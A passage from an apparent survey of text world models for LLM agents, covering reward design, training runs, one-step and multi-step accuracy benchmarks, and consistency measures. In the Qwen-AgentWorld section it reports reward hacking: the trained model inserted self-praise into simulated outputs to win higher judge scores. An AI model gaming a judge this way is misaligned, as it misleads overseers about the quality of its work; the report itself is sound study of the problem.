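where ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model sampled it. With ε = 0.2, the incentive to raise a token in the correct prediction ends once its probability has grown by 20%, and the incentive to lower one in a wrong prediction ends once it has fallen by 20%. This prevents one lucky sample from changing the model too much. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from a frozen copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

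If all four predictions had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from this prompt. So researchers often remove transitions that are too easy.

### What should the reward measure?

In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 31 small text games that Wang, Todd and colleagues had used to test GPT-4. After supervised fine-tuning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 only if string matching showed that the predicted state, game reward and completion flag were all correct. Overall accuracy rose from 32.9% to 57.0%. Most of the gain came from cases in which the state stayed the same, where accuracy rose from 38.9% to 73.6%. When the state changed, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 33.1%, compared with 51.6% for GPT-4.

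Web pages are too long for an all-or-nothing reward, so Wu and colleagues had the model predict a list of the page elements that change. The reward was the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted changes that are correct with the share of actual changes that the model predicted. This score rose from 49.9% to 65.1%. A program can calculate such rewards reliably, but an element counts as correct only if it matches exactly, so a harmless paraphrase scores no better than a factual error.

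RWML instead compares the meanings of the predicted and true observations. A separate *embedding model* turns each observation into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The reward is 1 if this distance is below a threshold (0.2 in ALFWorld) and 0 otherwise. The researchers found this binary reward harder to exploit than a graded one. They also tried having another language model judge the predictions, but it sometimes rewarded answers that only looked good.

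A second model, trained on a tenth of the data, was used to find easy transitions by predicting the rest. Discarding nine in ten of the transitions it predicted correctly left 15,813 examples for ALFWorld.

On unseen transitions, the share of predictions that earned the reward rose from 16.8% to 76.2% in ALFWorld and from 18.9% to 73.8% in τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The model was trained on this same measure, so the human ratings are more convincing. Annotators who didn't know which model had written a prediction checked whether it contained everything critical to the task. The share that passed rose from 11% to 67% in ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% in τ²-Bench, based on 100 predictions per model in each.

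Embeddings are poor at capturing small omissions. Removing one field from a tool's reply may hardly change the embedding, even if the agent needs that field. For tool replies, RWML therefore measures word overlap instead, but this has a similar problem, as a shopping example shows.

Suppose a customer wants a particular kind of waterproof sneaker. The real results page lists ten products, and in the recording the agent clicks on the only suitable one. Prediction A reproduces the other nine products word for word but omits the sneaker. Prediction B includes the sneaker but omits three irrelevant products. Prediction A has more words in common with the real page, but an agent reading it can't click on the right product.

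Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, propose a reward called BehR (Behavior Consistency Reward) for this problem. It uses a frozen language model as a *reference agent* and checks how probable the recorded next action a* is after the predicted observation ô and after the real one o:

ℓ(o) = (1 / |a*|) · log π_ref(a* | h, o)

R = −|ℓ(ô) − ℓ(o)|

Here |a*| is the number of tokens in the action, so ℓ is an average per token. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the click on the sneaker has ℓ = −0.2 after the real page, −3.0 after prediction A and −0.3 after prediction B. The rewards are then −2.8 for A and −0.1 for B. GRPO receives e^R, which is 0.06 for A and 0.90 for B. A page that listed only the sneaker would make the click more probable than the real page does, and the absolute value penalises that too.

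Huang and colleagues tested several measures by removing either irrelevant content or the target object from real observations. A useful measure should give a higher score when the target is still there:

| Measure | Irrelevant content removed | Target removed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.803 | 0.961 |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 0.859 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.466 | 0.824 |
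| BehR | 0.763 | 0.100 |

Every measure except exact match and BehR preferred the observation without the target.

They then used BehR to further train the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B world model from *From Word to World*. Exact-match accuracy in WebShop barely changed, from 79.1% to 79.2%. To see whether agents would behave more realistically in the simulated shop, the researchers took the tasks that an agent solves in the real environment and measured what share it still solved when they replayed the actions it had chosen while acting in the world model. This share rose from 0.345 to 0.483 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.760 to 0.840 for GPT-4o and from 0.730 to 0.740 for GPT-5.

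Qwen3-8B solved only 29 of the 200 WebShop tasks in the real environment, so its improvement amounts to only four tasks. GPT-4o's amounts to about three. The researchers also ran each training configuration only once. The overall pattern is better evidence, because BehR improved the share in 13 of the 16 combinations of agent, environment and base model and tied in the other three. GRPO with a word-overlap reward lowered the share for some of the weaker agents in WebShop.

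BehR training also reduced false successes in the world model. In TextWorld, the very small agent Qwen3-0.6B succeeded in the original world model on 85 of 200 tasks that it failed in the real game. After BehR training, that number fell to 19.

One weakness is that the reward depends on the reference agent. With two other reference agents, the share for GPT-4o in WebShop stayed at 0.763. BehR also checks only the recorded action, so a prediction could preserve that action but distort the alternatives. In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues consider reinforcement learning less mature than fine-tuning for this purpose, but they think the move towards rewards based on the agent's decisions is the right direction.

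### The largest training efforts

*WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 1.06 million trajectories, most of them from the open web. Programs that clicked at random supplied 293,000 trajectories. Agents that invented their own tasks supplied 38,000, and agents with assigned tasks supplied another 94,000, of which *WebWorld* kept only the successful ones. The collection also includes existing recordings and pages converted into other formats. Random clicking produces many pointless actions, so discarding failed attempts at assigned tasks does less harm here than it would if the whole collection came from task attempts.

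The team also deleted transitions in which the page stayed the same, because the usual cause was a slow or failed page load. "Nothing happens" is informative in a text game, but an unchanged web page may only mean that the recording program didn't wait long enough. The drawback is that the model is trained on few examples of clicks that really do nothing.

After this training, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples with written reasoning. This worked better than fine-tuning the base model on 10,000 such examples without the earlier training. On their own benchmark, which uses a language model as judge, WebWorld's predictions were about as good as those of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

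*Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026) covers seven domains: software tools, web search, computer terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop operating systems. The Qwen Team used more than 10 million trajectories to train two models, with 35 and 397 billion parameters. Training had three stages:

1. Continued pre-training on trajectories and on texts about fields such as law, medicine and finance, which a model needs in order to simulate a hospital's database, for example.
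2. Supervised fine-tuning on 7,094 examples with reasoning. Another model wrote three answers to each prompt, and the team kept the best if it was good enough.
3. Reinforcement learning with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO, on a pool of about 92,000 examples.

In the last stage, a language model scored each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The model being trained learned to exploit this by inserting praise for itself into the simulated output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". To counter this, the team based a tenth of the reward on programs that check whether an answer is right, and had the scoring model require exact matches wherever the output was predictable. Training also collapsed when the team took many prediction targets from the same trajectory, so they used only one from each.

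The team then tested the models on 2,170 transitions from real environments, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5.4 (58.3), Claude Opus 4.6 (57.8), Claude Opus 4.8 (56.6), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (56.0) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (54.6). It was strongest in software engineering and scored below several of these models in the three domains with graphical interfaces. Its 0.4-point lead over GPT-5.4 is small, especially since the judge scored the same five qualities that Qwen-AgentWorld had trained on. The gains from world-model training are more informative. The larger model improved from 54.7 to 58.7, and the smaller one from 47.7 to 56.4, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.6.

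### What transfers to unseen environments?

Rules transfer well between similar environments. In *From Word to World*, agents had about the same success rate in the ALFWorld world model as in the real environment, even with new layouts and room types. The prompt lists what is in each new room, so this tests whether the model can apply familiar rules to different objects and places, not whether it can predict what an unfamiliar room contains.

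Training one model on several environments also helps. With 1,000 trajectories from each environment, a joint model generally learned faster and reached higher accuracy than models trained on a single environment, particularly in TextWorld and WebShop. StableToolBench was the exception, perhaps because its single tool calls have little in common with the other environments.

The Qwen Team found transfer across more distant domains when they used reinforcement learning to train a model on terminal transitions alone. The model had no earlier world-model training. Its score for terminals rose from 32.8 to 47.0 in 100 training steps. It also improved from 52.0 to 63.5 in software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 in web search and from 53.5 to 58.5 for software tools. The team concludes that the model learned general knowledge about how environments respond to actions. But the gains in the other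 domains appeared within the first ten steps, so some of the improvement may come from learning what kind of answer the judge scores highly.

A more practical test measured whether practice in simulated environments helped an agent, rather than how a language model rated the predictions. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model simulated 4,000 environments from OpenClaw, a platform for personal AI agents that was absent from its training data, and the team trained an agent in them. The agent's score on QwenClawBench, a benchmark of such tasks, rose from 47.9 to 55.0. The score was 47.8 when the simulator was Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model without Qwen-AgentWorld's training.

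Specific facts transfer much less well than rules. A model that has learned how search engines format their results still can't predict what today's results are. Web search was the hardest domain for every model the Qwen Team tested, with a best score of 37.8, compared with 68.5 in software engineering. During the smaller model's reinforcement learning, factual accuracy improved more than the other four qualities but remained the lowest throughout.

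## How accurate is a prediction of one step, and which changes are missed?

A one-step test gives a world model the true history or state and an action, then compares the model's prediction with what the environment does. Mistakes can't build up because each test item starts from the true history or state. In the first large test of this kind for language models, from 2024, GPT-4 at best correctly predicted about six in ten of the steps in which something changed.

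### GPT-4 in 31 small games

Wang and colleagues built a dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, of 76,369 transitions from the 31 text games described earlier. To collect them, a program followed each game's known solution and tried every other valid action along the way. The researchers then drew a test set of 2,954 transitions. For each verb, such as "take" or "cook", they picked up to ten transitions in which the action changes the state and up to ten in which it doesn't.

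GPT-4 received the current state, the action, one or two worked examples from another game and, in most conditions, the game's rules. Each cell below gives GPT-4's accuracy (%) when something changes, followed by its accuracy when nothing does.

| Rules and output | Whole step | Action's direct effect | Environment's own change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's rules, full state | 59.9 / 63.5 | 77.1 / 77.5 | 38.6 / 73.8 |
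| Expert's rules, changes only | 51.6 / 73.9 | 68.4 / 90.2 | 22.2 / 92.3 |
| GPT-4's rules, full state | 59.0 / 62.8 | 76.1 / 73.0 | 44.1 / 61.9 |
| GPT-4's rules, changes only | 59.5 / 72.2 | 75.2 / 89.5 | 49.7 / 93.8 |
| No rules, full state | 54.1 / 56.6 | 70.8 / 65.3 | 24.4 / 73.0 |
| No rules, changes only | 52.2 / 70.4 | 67.7 / 84.6 | 22.3 / 91.7 |

The rules made the most difference to changes that the environment makes by itself. This is probably because a model can infer from general knowledge that a stove heats a pot, but not by how many degrees per step in this game.

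GPT-4 handled most simple yes-or-no properties well. Its errors were mostly in properties that need arithmetic, such as an object's temperature or how long some food has been too warm. It also had trouble with a camera's focus and aperture, and with whether a light bulb is on, which depends on the rest of the circuit.

Four of the researchers then did the same task on five games and got 80% right, compared with 49% for GPT-4. This comparison is less informative than it looks because the researchers chose the five games in which GPT-4 was worst at predicting the effects of actions, then picked transitions so that GPT-4 would be right on about half of them. The task is possible for people but not always easy. Their scores ranged from 50% in a game about clean energy to 99% in one about bath water. In a photography game, people got 83% right and GPT-4 got none.

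### Prompted and fine-tuned models

*From Word to World* reports a one-step test with newer models and five environments. A prediction counts as an exact match only if both the observation and the flag for task completion are identical to the real ones. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Examples in the prompt | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
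| GPT-4o | 0 | 44.5 | 45.8 | 7.9 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 56.9 | 49.0 | 14.1 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | – | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 |

In ScienceWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 57% of its one-step predictions right without examples and 73% with three, while a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B got 98.6%, even though Claude is a far more capable model. Three examples can teach Claude little science, but they can show it how ScienceWorld words its replies, such as "No known action matches that input" for an invalid command. The fine-tuned Qwen model had seen these replies many times in training.

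The same explanation probably applies to GPT-5. Without examples, it did worse than the older GPT-4o in ALFWorld and much worse in ScienceWorld. With three examples, it did better than GPT-4o in ALFWorld and matched it in ScienceWorld. Three examples would hardly have taught GPT-5 what happens in a kitchen, so without them it was probably predicting many of the right events in the wrong words.

The scores for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld also benefit from having the full initial state in the prompt, which the other environments don't provide, so an agent exploring an unfamiliar kitchen couldn't expect 99.9% accuracy. However, the state is incomplete in the ScienceWorld prompt that Li and colleagues print, because the entries for the kitchen and the living room repeat the description of the bathroom.

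The 98.6% also applies to the kinds of steps that GPT-4o takes, because GPT-4o produced the recordings. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) measured accuracy in ScienceWorld while an agent was learning. A world model that kept training alongside the agent predicted 84–86% of observations exactly. The accuracy of an initially identical model that was not trained further fell from 81% to 68%, probably because the agent increasingly reached situations that the model had not seen in training.

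In StableToolBench, no prompted model produced a single exact match. Their scores for word overlap (F1) were between 6% and 14%. The fine-tuned Qwen model reached 48.9% exact match and 79.2% F1. (The paper's text gives 49% as the F1 score, but its table of results shows that this is the exact match.)

### Two faults of exact match

Exact match counts a harmless paraphrase as an error. When an agent examines a wooden door in one TextWorld game, the game replies "it is what it is, a wooden door", but the fine-tuned model predicts "The wooden door looks well-built." Neither sentence helps the agent unlock the door, yet the prediction scores zero. TextWorld picks among many such phrases, so Li and colleagues treat their exact-match score of 70.6% as a lower bound.

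The model trained in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* would do even worse on this measure, because it learned to leave out ALFWorld's object numbers. It predicts "a knife" where the environment prints "knife 1", so its prediction would fail exact match even when the knife is there. The agent can still use the prediction to decide where to look, but it needs the number to pick up the knife, because the command has to be "take knife 1 from countertop 1".

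Exact match can also have the opposite fault of rewarding a model for predicting that nothing happens. Wu and colleagues report separate scores for changed and unchanged states in the 31 small games, and these imply that nothing changes in about 59% of the test set. A program that always copied the current state would therefore score about 59%, assuming the game's score also stays the same. It would get every change wrong, yet score higher than their model trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward (57.0%) and not far below GPT-4 (64.8%).

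In one of Wang and colleagues' conditions, GPT-3.5 was given the expert's rules and had to list only the changes that the environment makes by itself. It was right 74.2% of the time when nothing changed, but only 0.4% of the time when something did.

Copying the previous observation can give a correct prediction even when the state has changed. In a WebShop example from *From Word to World*, the agent opens a pair of pyjamas, clicks on "x-large" and then on the colour "multi 7". The part of the page shown in the paper is the same after all three clicks. A model could copy the page twice and match it without registering which size the agent chose, even though the size determines whether the purchase succeeds. Such steps may partly explain why prompted models score over 50% in a shop whose catalogue they can't see.

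Reporting changed and unchanged steps separately fixes part of the problem. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) replaces text comparison with a choice between two real pages, one that followed the action and one that followed a different action from the same starting point. The prediction succeeds if a judge can tell which page it describes. A paraphrase passes this test, while a copy of the old page gives the judge little evidence for either choice. However, a prediction can also pass by mentioning one distinctive detail and getting the rest wrong. *MemWM* (2026) proposes a score called Structured State Fidelity, which measures whether the prediction preserves the facts that matter to the agent's behaviour.

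Model judges also make mistakes. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Terra to check answers obtained by running real software. In one case, the model added up values from a database history, got 4,830 and rejected the recorded answer of 4,986, but replaying the database commands gave 4,986.

### How well do current models do?

GlobeBench, which Saban and colleagues released in October 2026, has 1,632 one-step items from software development, business systems, games, mathematics and science, and customer dialogue. Each contains a history and a final action, and the correct answer comes from executing that action. A program compares the prediction with this answer and ignores harmless differences, such as the order of fields. A language model judges only the cases that the program can't settle.

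GPT-6 Astra got 49.6% of the items right, and Grok 4.6 came second with 28.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.4%, but safeguards against cyberattacks blocked its answers to 675 items, which counted as failures. It got about 45% of the other items right. There were 631 items that no model got right.

Specially trained models also scored low here. The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 14.5%, and a world model from Patronus AI, the company behind GlobeBench, scored 5.2%. Training may still have improved Qwen-AgentWorld, because Saban and colleagues did not test the model it started from.

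These scores are low mainly because of 945 items called audits. Each audit has a long, artificially generated history and ends with an action that requests a detailed report, which depends on events throughout that history. A prediction is wrong if any value in the report is wrong. When the relevant event was at most 40 turns back, which excludes nearly all the audits, GPT-6 Astra got 73.5% right and the 20 models averaged 42.3%. For events further back, the average was 11.4%.

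Most wrong answers looked like proper replies. In 53% of the failures where a model gave an answer, at least one value contradicted the true state. Sorting such errors by cause is most useful, because a larger model or a better prompt can remove only some of them.

### Hidden facts

Some of the facts a model has to predict aren't in the prompt. In a StableToolBench example, an agent asks for the bank codes of Japan. The real tool returns ABN AMRO Clearing Tokyo with the code FCTOJPJ1XXX, followed by many other entries. The fine-tuned model has learned the format of the tool's replies but not the codes, so it returns a correctly formatted list with invented entries, including "Mukamal Bank" and the code 01234567.

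Other hidden facts are never stated but can be worked out from the history. In one GlobeBench audit, whether a request to change a resource's status succeeds depends on a number that the environment never displays. The history contains the starting information and 49 actions that set or change the number. GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct value, 89, and correctly predicted that the first request would succeed. Grok 4.6 arrived at 262, applied all the later formulas correctly to this wrong number, and predicted that the request would be refused.

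Better models can fix this kind of error. GPT-6 Astra passed 56 of the 76 audits of this type, while the other 19 models together passed 0.3% of their attempts.

### Indirect effects

An action can change things that its description doesn't mention. Suppose block A is on block B, B is on the table, and the agent moves A to the table. B is now "clear", meaning that nothing is on top of it. If the rules also define a block as "stable" when it is clear and on the table, B becomes stable too. Researchers call such consequences *ramifications*. *ProRAC* (2025) reports that a language model recognised that the block it had moved was clear but missed that the other block was clear too. The models also sometimes changed objects unrelated to the action.

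*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) added indirect effects of actions, such as whether something is "stable", to eight standard planning problems. Each prompt described the rules and a sequence of 1, 10 or 19 actions, then asked about the resulting state. When the models had to list the properties themselves, GPT-4o answered no question correctly and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered 18.4% correctly. GPT-4o often left out the indirect effects completely, even though the prompt defined them.

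The 18.4% is based on very few questions. The reported standard errors imply that o1-preview got 7 out of 38 right. Accuracy also depended heavily on the question format. After a single action, GPT-4o answered 81% of true-or-false questions about ramifications correctly and o1-preview 86%, where guessing would give 50%. So the models could often recognise an indirect effect when they were shown it, but didn't include it when they had to produce a complete list, as a world model must.

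GlobeBench is the closest thing to a retest with current models. Its results look as bad as the earlier ones mainly because of how the items are grouped. The 20 models averaged 43.5% when an action changed nothing and 5.1% when it changed something the action didn't name. Almost all the items in the second group are audits, which the researchers put in that group by definition instead of measuring what the action changed. On the 24 items where they did measure it, the average was 51.9%. The 32 items designed specifically to test side effects had an average of 38.3%, about twice the average for the whole benchmark.

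This is far better than GPT-4o's score of zero, although the two tests are too different to compare directly. Current models still miss many indirect effects, but GlobeBench provides little evidence that these are harder for them to predict than other changes.

### Arithmetic

In ActionReasoningBench, numerical questions were much harder than others even without the added ramifications. After one action, GPT-4o correctly answered 82.5% of questions about the action's effects, but only 11.1% of questions that required a number, such as how many actions are now possible. To answer that question, a model has to find and count every possible action. Wang and colleagues' results for temperatures show a similar weakness in GPT-4.

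Arithmetic errors are harder to separate from memory errors in current models. In the audit, Grok 4.6 calculated correctly but started from the wrong number. Saban and colleagues read 22 items closely and found that the models differed mostly in the hidden state they tracked, not in how they applied the rules. The sample is small, but it suggests that a calculator alone wouldn't be enough, because the model also has to give it the right numbers.

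### Commands that should fail

Predicting success for a command that would actually fail is especially harmful, because the agent then plans its next steps around something that never happened. Many failures can't be predicted from common sense. In ALFWorld, "take pillow 1" returns "Nothing happens" even when the agent is standing in front of the pillow, because the program only accepts "take pillow 1 from bed 1". Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model correctly predicted this failure, although success would be a reasonable prediction based on ordinary English alone.

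Prompts can address this problem. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) prompts the model in ScienceWorld to predict invalid commands and unmet preconditions faithfully and not to "sugar-coat" them. Training can nearly eliminate the problem in a single environment. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, the ScienceWorld model that kept training predicted 99% of the game's rejections, and 99% of the rejections it predicted were real.

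Failures that depend on earlier events are harder to predict. In one GlobeBench game, the agent tried to craft another charge for a banana. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that this would work and leave the banana with two charges out of two, which would have been reasonable based on the last command alone. The attempt failed because the agent had already used up its crafting quota, under a limit set eleven turns earlier.

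Across GlobeBench, the models got 53% of the items right when the correct reply was an error or a refusal, and 16% when the action succeeded. Nearly all the failure items are short, unlike the audits, so this gap doesn't show that failures are easier to predict. Among items built in the same way, the gap was under five percentage points. The models predicted errors for only 1.2% of the actions that succeeded, so they weren't simply predicting errors everywhere.

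An accepted command can also make the task fail. In ScienceWorld, using "focus on" with the wrong object can end the episode, leaving the agent no chance to recover. The same model that identified 99% of rejected commands predicted only 73–75% of the steps that ended an episode.

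## What happens when predictions are chained over many steps?

To predict several steps ahead, a world model usually has to use its own earlier predictions as input, so a mistake stays in the history and may affect later predictions.

Researchers call this problem *compounding error*. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces it back to earlier work on model-based reinforcement learning and concludes that no known remedy eliminates it.

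If each prediction is correct with probability p and errors are independent, the probability that n predictions in a row are all correct is pⁿ. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model predicts 99.87% of single steps correctly in ALFWorld, so about 96% of 30-step sequences would contain no error (0.9987³⁰ ≈ 0.96). In WebShop it predicts 79% correctly, so only about 10% of ten-step sequences would contain no error (0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.095).

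Agents can do better than this suggests because many errors don't affect the task. For example, an agent can still unlock a wooden door if the model describes it in the wrong words. Agents can also do worse, because one error can cause others. If errors were independent, a ten-step WebShop sequence would contain about two wrong predictions on average. But if the model loses an important fact at step 2, every later prediction may be wrong.

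*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a program that limits how much each user may request. Someone edits the program to reject any request for 1, so a later request for 1 fails. The next request, for 3, succeeds, but the program reports a total of 3 instead of 4. A model that fails to predict the rejection will probably get the total wrong too.

In each of the benchmark's 255 scenarios, a program is edited and then called 40 times. The main score covers only the replies that the edit changes. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, predicted 54–62% of these replies correctly when the prompt contained the correct earlier replies, but only 25–33% when it contained their own earlier predictions. None of the four predicted more than 1.2% of scenarios correctly from start to finish.

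Part of this gap arises because the correct earlier replies contain some of the answers, not because errors compound. Repeating the latest reply to the same call scores 19% when the earlier replies are correct, but 2% when they are predictions.

In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a single error by adding a false weekly loss of $5,000 to a model's description of the state of a simulated company, CEO-Bench. When the model predicted one step at a time from its own output, its score out of 100 fell by 8 to 14 points for every prediction length from one to ten steps. Adding a false fact unrelated to the scored figures had almost no effect.

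### Acting in a predicted world

*From Word to World* tests whether the command sequences that agents find in a world model work in the real environment. An agent attempts each task first in the real environment and then in the world model. The researchers then replay the commands it gave in the world model in the real environment. The agent can't change course during the replay, even if a command fails.

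The consistency ratio is the success rate on replay divided by the success rate in the real environment. The table shows averages over seven agents, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all run with the fine-tuned Qwen world model. The second column is calculated from the world model's one-step accuracy, assuming that errors are independent.

| Environment | Ten steps without error, if independent | Success in real environment | Success in world model | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
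|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 87% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 3% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 10% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The simple calculation is a poor guide to usefulness in TextWorld. Almost every ten-step sequence should contain an error, yet the ratio is 0.92, probably because many of the errors are only differences in wording. WebShop has higher one-step accuracy but a much lower ratio. Its errors are more likely to concern the products themselves, and an agent can't buy a product that exists only in the world model's predictions.

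When Li and colleagues started the WebShop simulation from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%. Once the world model had a list of real products, it could apparently simulate the rest of the purchase well enough. The ratios in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld also benefit from real information, because the prompt includes the full initial state.

Weaker agents generally had lower ratios. GPT-4o-mini's was 0.70 in ScienceWorld and 0.16 in WebShop, although its WebShop success rate fell from only 6% to 1%. Li and colleagues suggest that weaker agents take actions unlike those in the GPT-4o training data. They write that the ratios of stronger agents such as GPT-5 reliably exceed 0.90, but they report 0.61 for GPT-5 in WebShop.

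### What the consistency ratio leaves out

The ratio compares only the number of tasks solved, so it is 1 even if an agent solves tasks A and B in the real environment and its replayed commands solve C and D instead. It can also exceed 1. For GPT-4.1 in ScienceWorld it was 1.07, because the replays succeeded on more tasks than the agent had solved directly. A ratio above 1 doesn't mean that the world model predicted the environment perfectly.

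Huang and colleagues evaluated BehR training with a measure that avoids this problem. Their *pairwise* consistency ratio is the share of directly solved tasks that the replays also solve. In the example with tasks A to D, it is 0.

The two measures can differ widely. In WebShop, with the same Qwen world model before BehR training, GPT-5 had an ordinary ratio of 0.91 but a pairwise ratio of 0.73. It solved 78 of 200 tasks directly and 71 on replay, but only 57 both ways. For Qwen3-8B, the ratios were 0.83 and 0.35. It solved 29 tasks directly and 24 on replay, but only 10 both ways.

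Some of the disagreement may come from the agent, which could choose differently on a second attempt even in the real shop. Huang and colleagues reduced this variation by running the agents at temperature 0.

Both ratios also depend on how researchers run the agent. With the same world model, GPT-5's ordinary ratio in WebShop was 0.61 in Li and colleagues' experiment and 0.91 in Huang and colleagues'. GPT-5's direct success rate also differed, at 51% in the first experiment and 39% in the second.

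Neither ratio measures false successes, where the world model marks a task complete but the replay fails. In ScienceWorld, GPT-4-turbo succeeded on 36.8% of tasks directly, 50.0% in the world model and 36.6% on replay. Its consistency ratio was 0.99, although more than a quarter of its successes in the world model were false. These false successes matter when the world model is used to compare agents or to generate successful examples for training.

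### How accuracy falls with length

*What's the Plan?* (Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor, 2024) tested whether seven language models could predict the state that results from a given starting state and list of actions. The tasks came from five standard planning problems, such as moving cars by ferry. The average success rate was 80% lower after seven actions than after one. Llama 3 70B matched GPT-4 Turbo after one action but fell well behind on longer sequences.

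A review of 30 mistakes found two common kinds. In one, the model put an object in two places at once, such as a ball both in a robot's grip and in a room. In the other, it ignored an action and so predicted that a car already on the ferry was still at the dock. These models are now old, but their mistakes show that a world model stays accurate only if it also removes whatever each change makes false.

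In 2026, Wang, Gao and colleagues measured the decline more carefully by keeping the final observation the same and moving the starting point further back, so longer predictions didn't have harder targets. They trained several versions of a world model on the same data. The table gives the versions' ScienceWorld scores, which measure how well the predicted facts match the true ones.

| Method | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
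|---|---|---|---|
| Predict each observation from the previous predictions | 94.5 | 84.7 | 73.7 |
| Predict the final observation directly from all the actions | 97.0 | 91.2 | 79.6 |
| Update a written summary of the state, one step at a time | 93.3 | 88.6 | 85.4 |
| Write all the changes to the summary in a single pass | 96.4 | 92.5 | 89.4 |

Direct prediction still lost 17 points, although it never uses a predicted observation as input. Working out the combined effect of ten actions is therefore difficult in itself, apart from the problem of feeding errors back.

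The single-pass method works best over ten steps. The model first summarises the history as a list of facts, then writes the changes that each action will cause, and a program applies them. In ScienceWorld, most of the improvement over the first method seems to come from the summary, since updating it one step at a time already reaches 85.4. In CEO-Bench, the step-by-step version scored 72.2 after ten steps, compared with 81.7 for the single-pass method. The planted $5,000 loss lowered the single-pass method's score by 1.7 points on average, compared with 11.1 for the step-by-step version.

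The single-pass method needs all the actions in advance, which an agent can't provide if it chooses each action after reading the previous reply. Wang, Gao and colleagues haven't tested whether the method improves an agent's planning.

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) looked at longer sequences in websites and desktop software. Three models first had to choose which of two observations would follow an action. The wrong option was a similar-looking observation from the same recording. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 77% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 86%. The models then had to write a plan for a whole task, which a language model checked against a tutorial. Only 50%, 55% and 65% of the plans passed, respectively.

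Mei and colleagues conclude that language models understand immediate changes but struggle over long horizons. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the immediate changes were tested by choosing between two options, which is easier than writing a plan and which random guessing would get right half the time. Writing a plan also tests whether the model can choose actions, not just predict their results. Both samples were small, with 100 two-option questions and 40 planning questions.

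### Tutorials

R-WoM (Retrieval-augmented World Model) gives the world model written instructions for the software it is simulating. In Mei and colleagues' example, the task is to insert a screenshot at the cursor in a document. An agent relying on general knowledge loses the cursor's position and gets stuck, while one with a tutorial uses the "Insert Image" command and keeps the position. The system rewrites the task as a search query, retrieves several passages and has a language model rank them, because a simple search for "fork chatgpt" might return general Git instructions instead of instructions for the relevant site.

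With tutorials in the prompt, 85–95% of the written plans passed the check. This is partly because the model could now read the kind of instructions that the checker used. The results for complete tasks are more informative. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the success rates (%) on selected tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop software, and from WebArena were:

| Method | OSWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
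| Agent alone | 28.5 | 28.9 |
| Agent with tutorials | 27.8 | 32.8 |
| Agent with a world model but no tutorials (WebDreamer) | 31.2 | 31.9 |
| R-WoM | 38.5 | 34.6 |

Tutorials helped in OSWorld only when the agent also used a world model, but in WebArena they provided most of the gain by themselves. R-WoM differs from WebDreamer in other ways, such as ranking predicted outcomes against each other instead of scoring each separately, so not all of its advantage comes from tutorials. But success rose further when people picked the best tutorial for each task, which suggests accurate instructions matter.

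Many programs have no good tutorials, so Mei and colleagues generated about 1,300 for them from recordings of other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on OSWorld then rose from 45.8% to 49.3%, compared with 46.4% for WebDreamer.

### A memory of facts and rules

*MemWM* (August 2026) instead gives the world model a memory built from past experience. The memory stores rules, earlier states and facts that the model tends to get wrong, such as a product's price. Before each prediction, the system retrieves the entries that match the current situation and action. If an entry contradicts what has happened in the current episode, the episode takes priority.

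The researchers measured the benefit with their Structured State Fidelity score. In ALFWorld, a small language model turns the predicted and true observations into lists of facts. The score is then the F1 for these facts, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of predicted facts that are true and R is the share of true facts that the model predicted.

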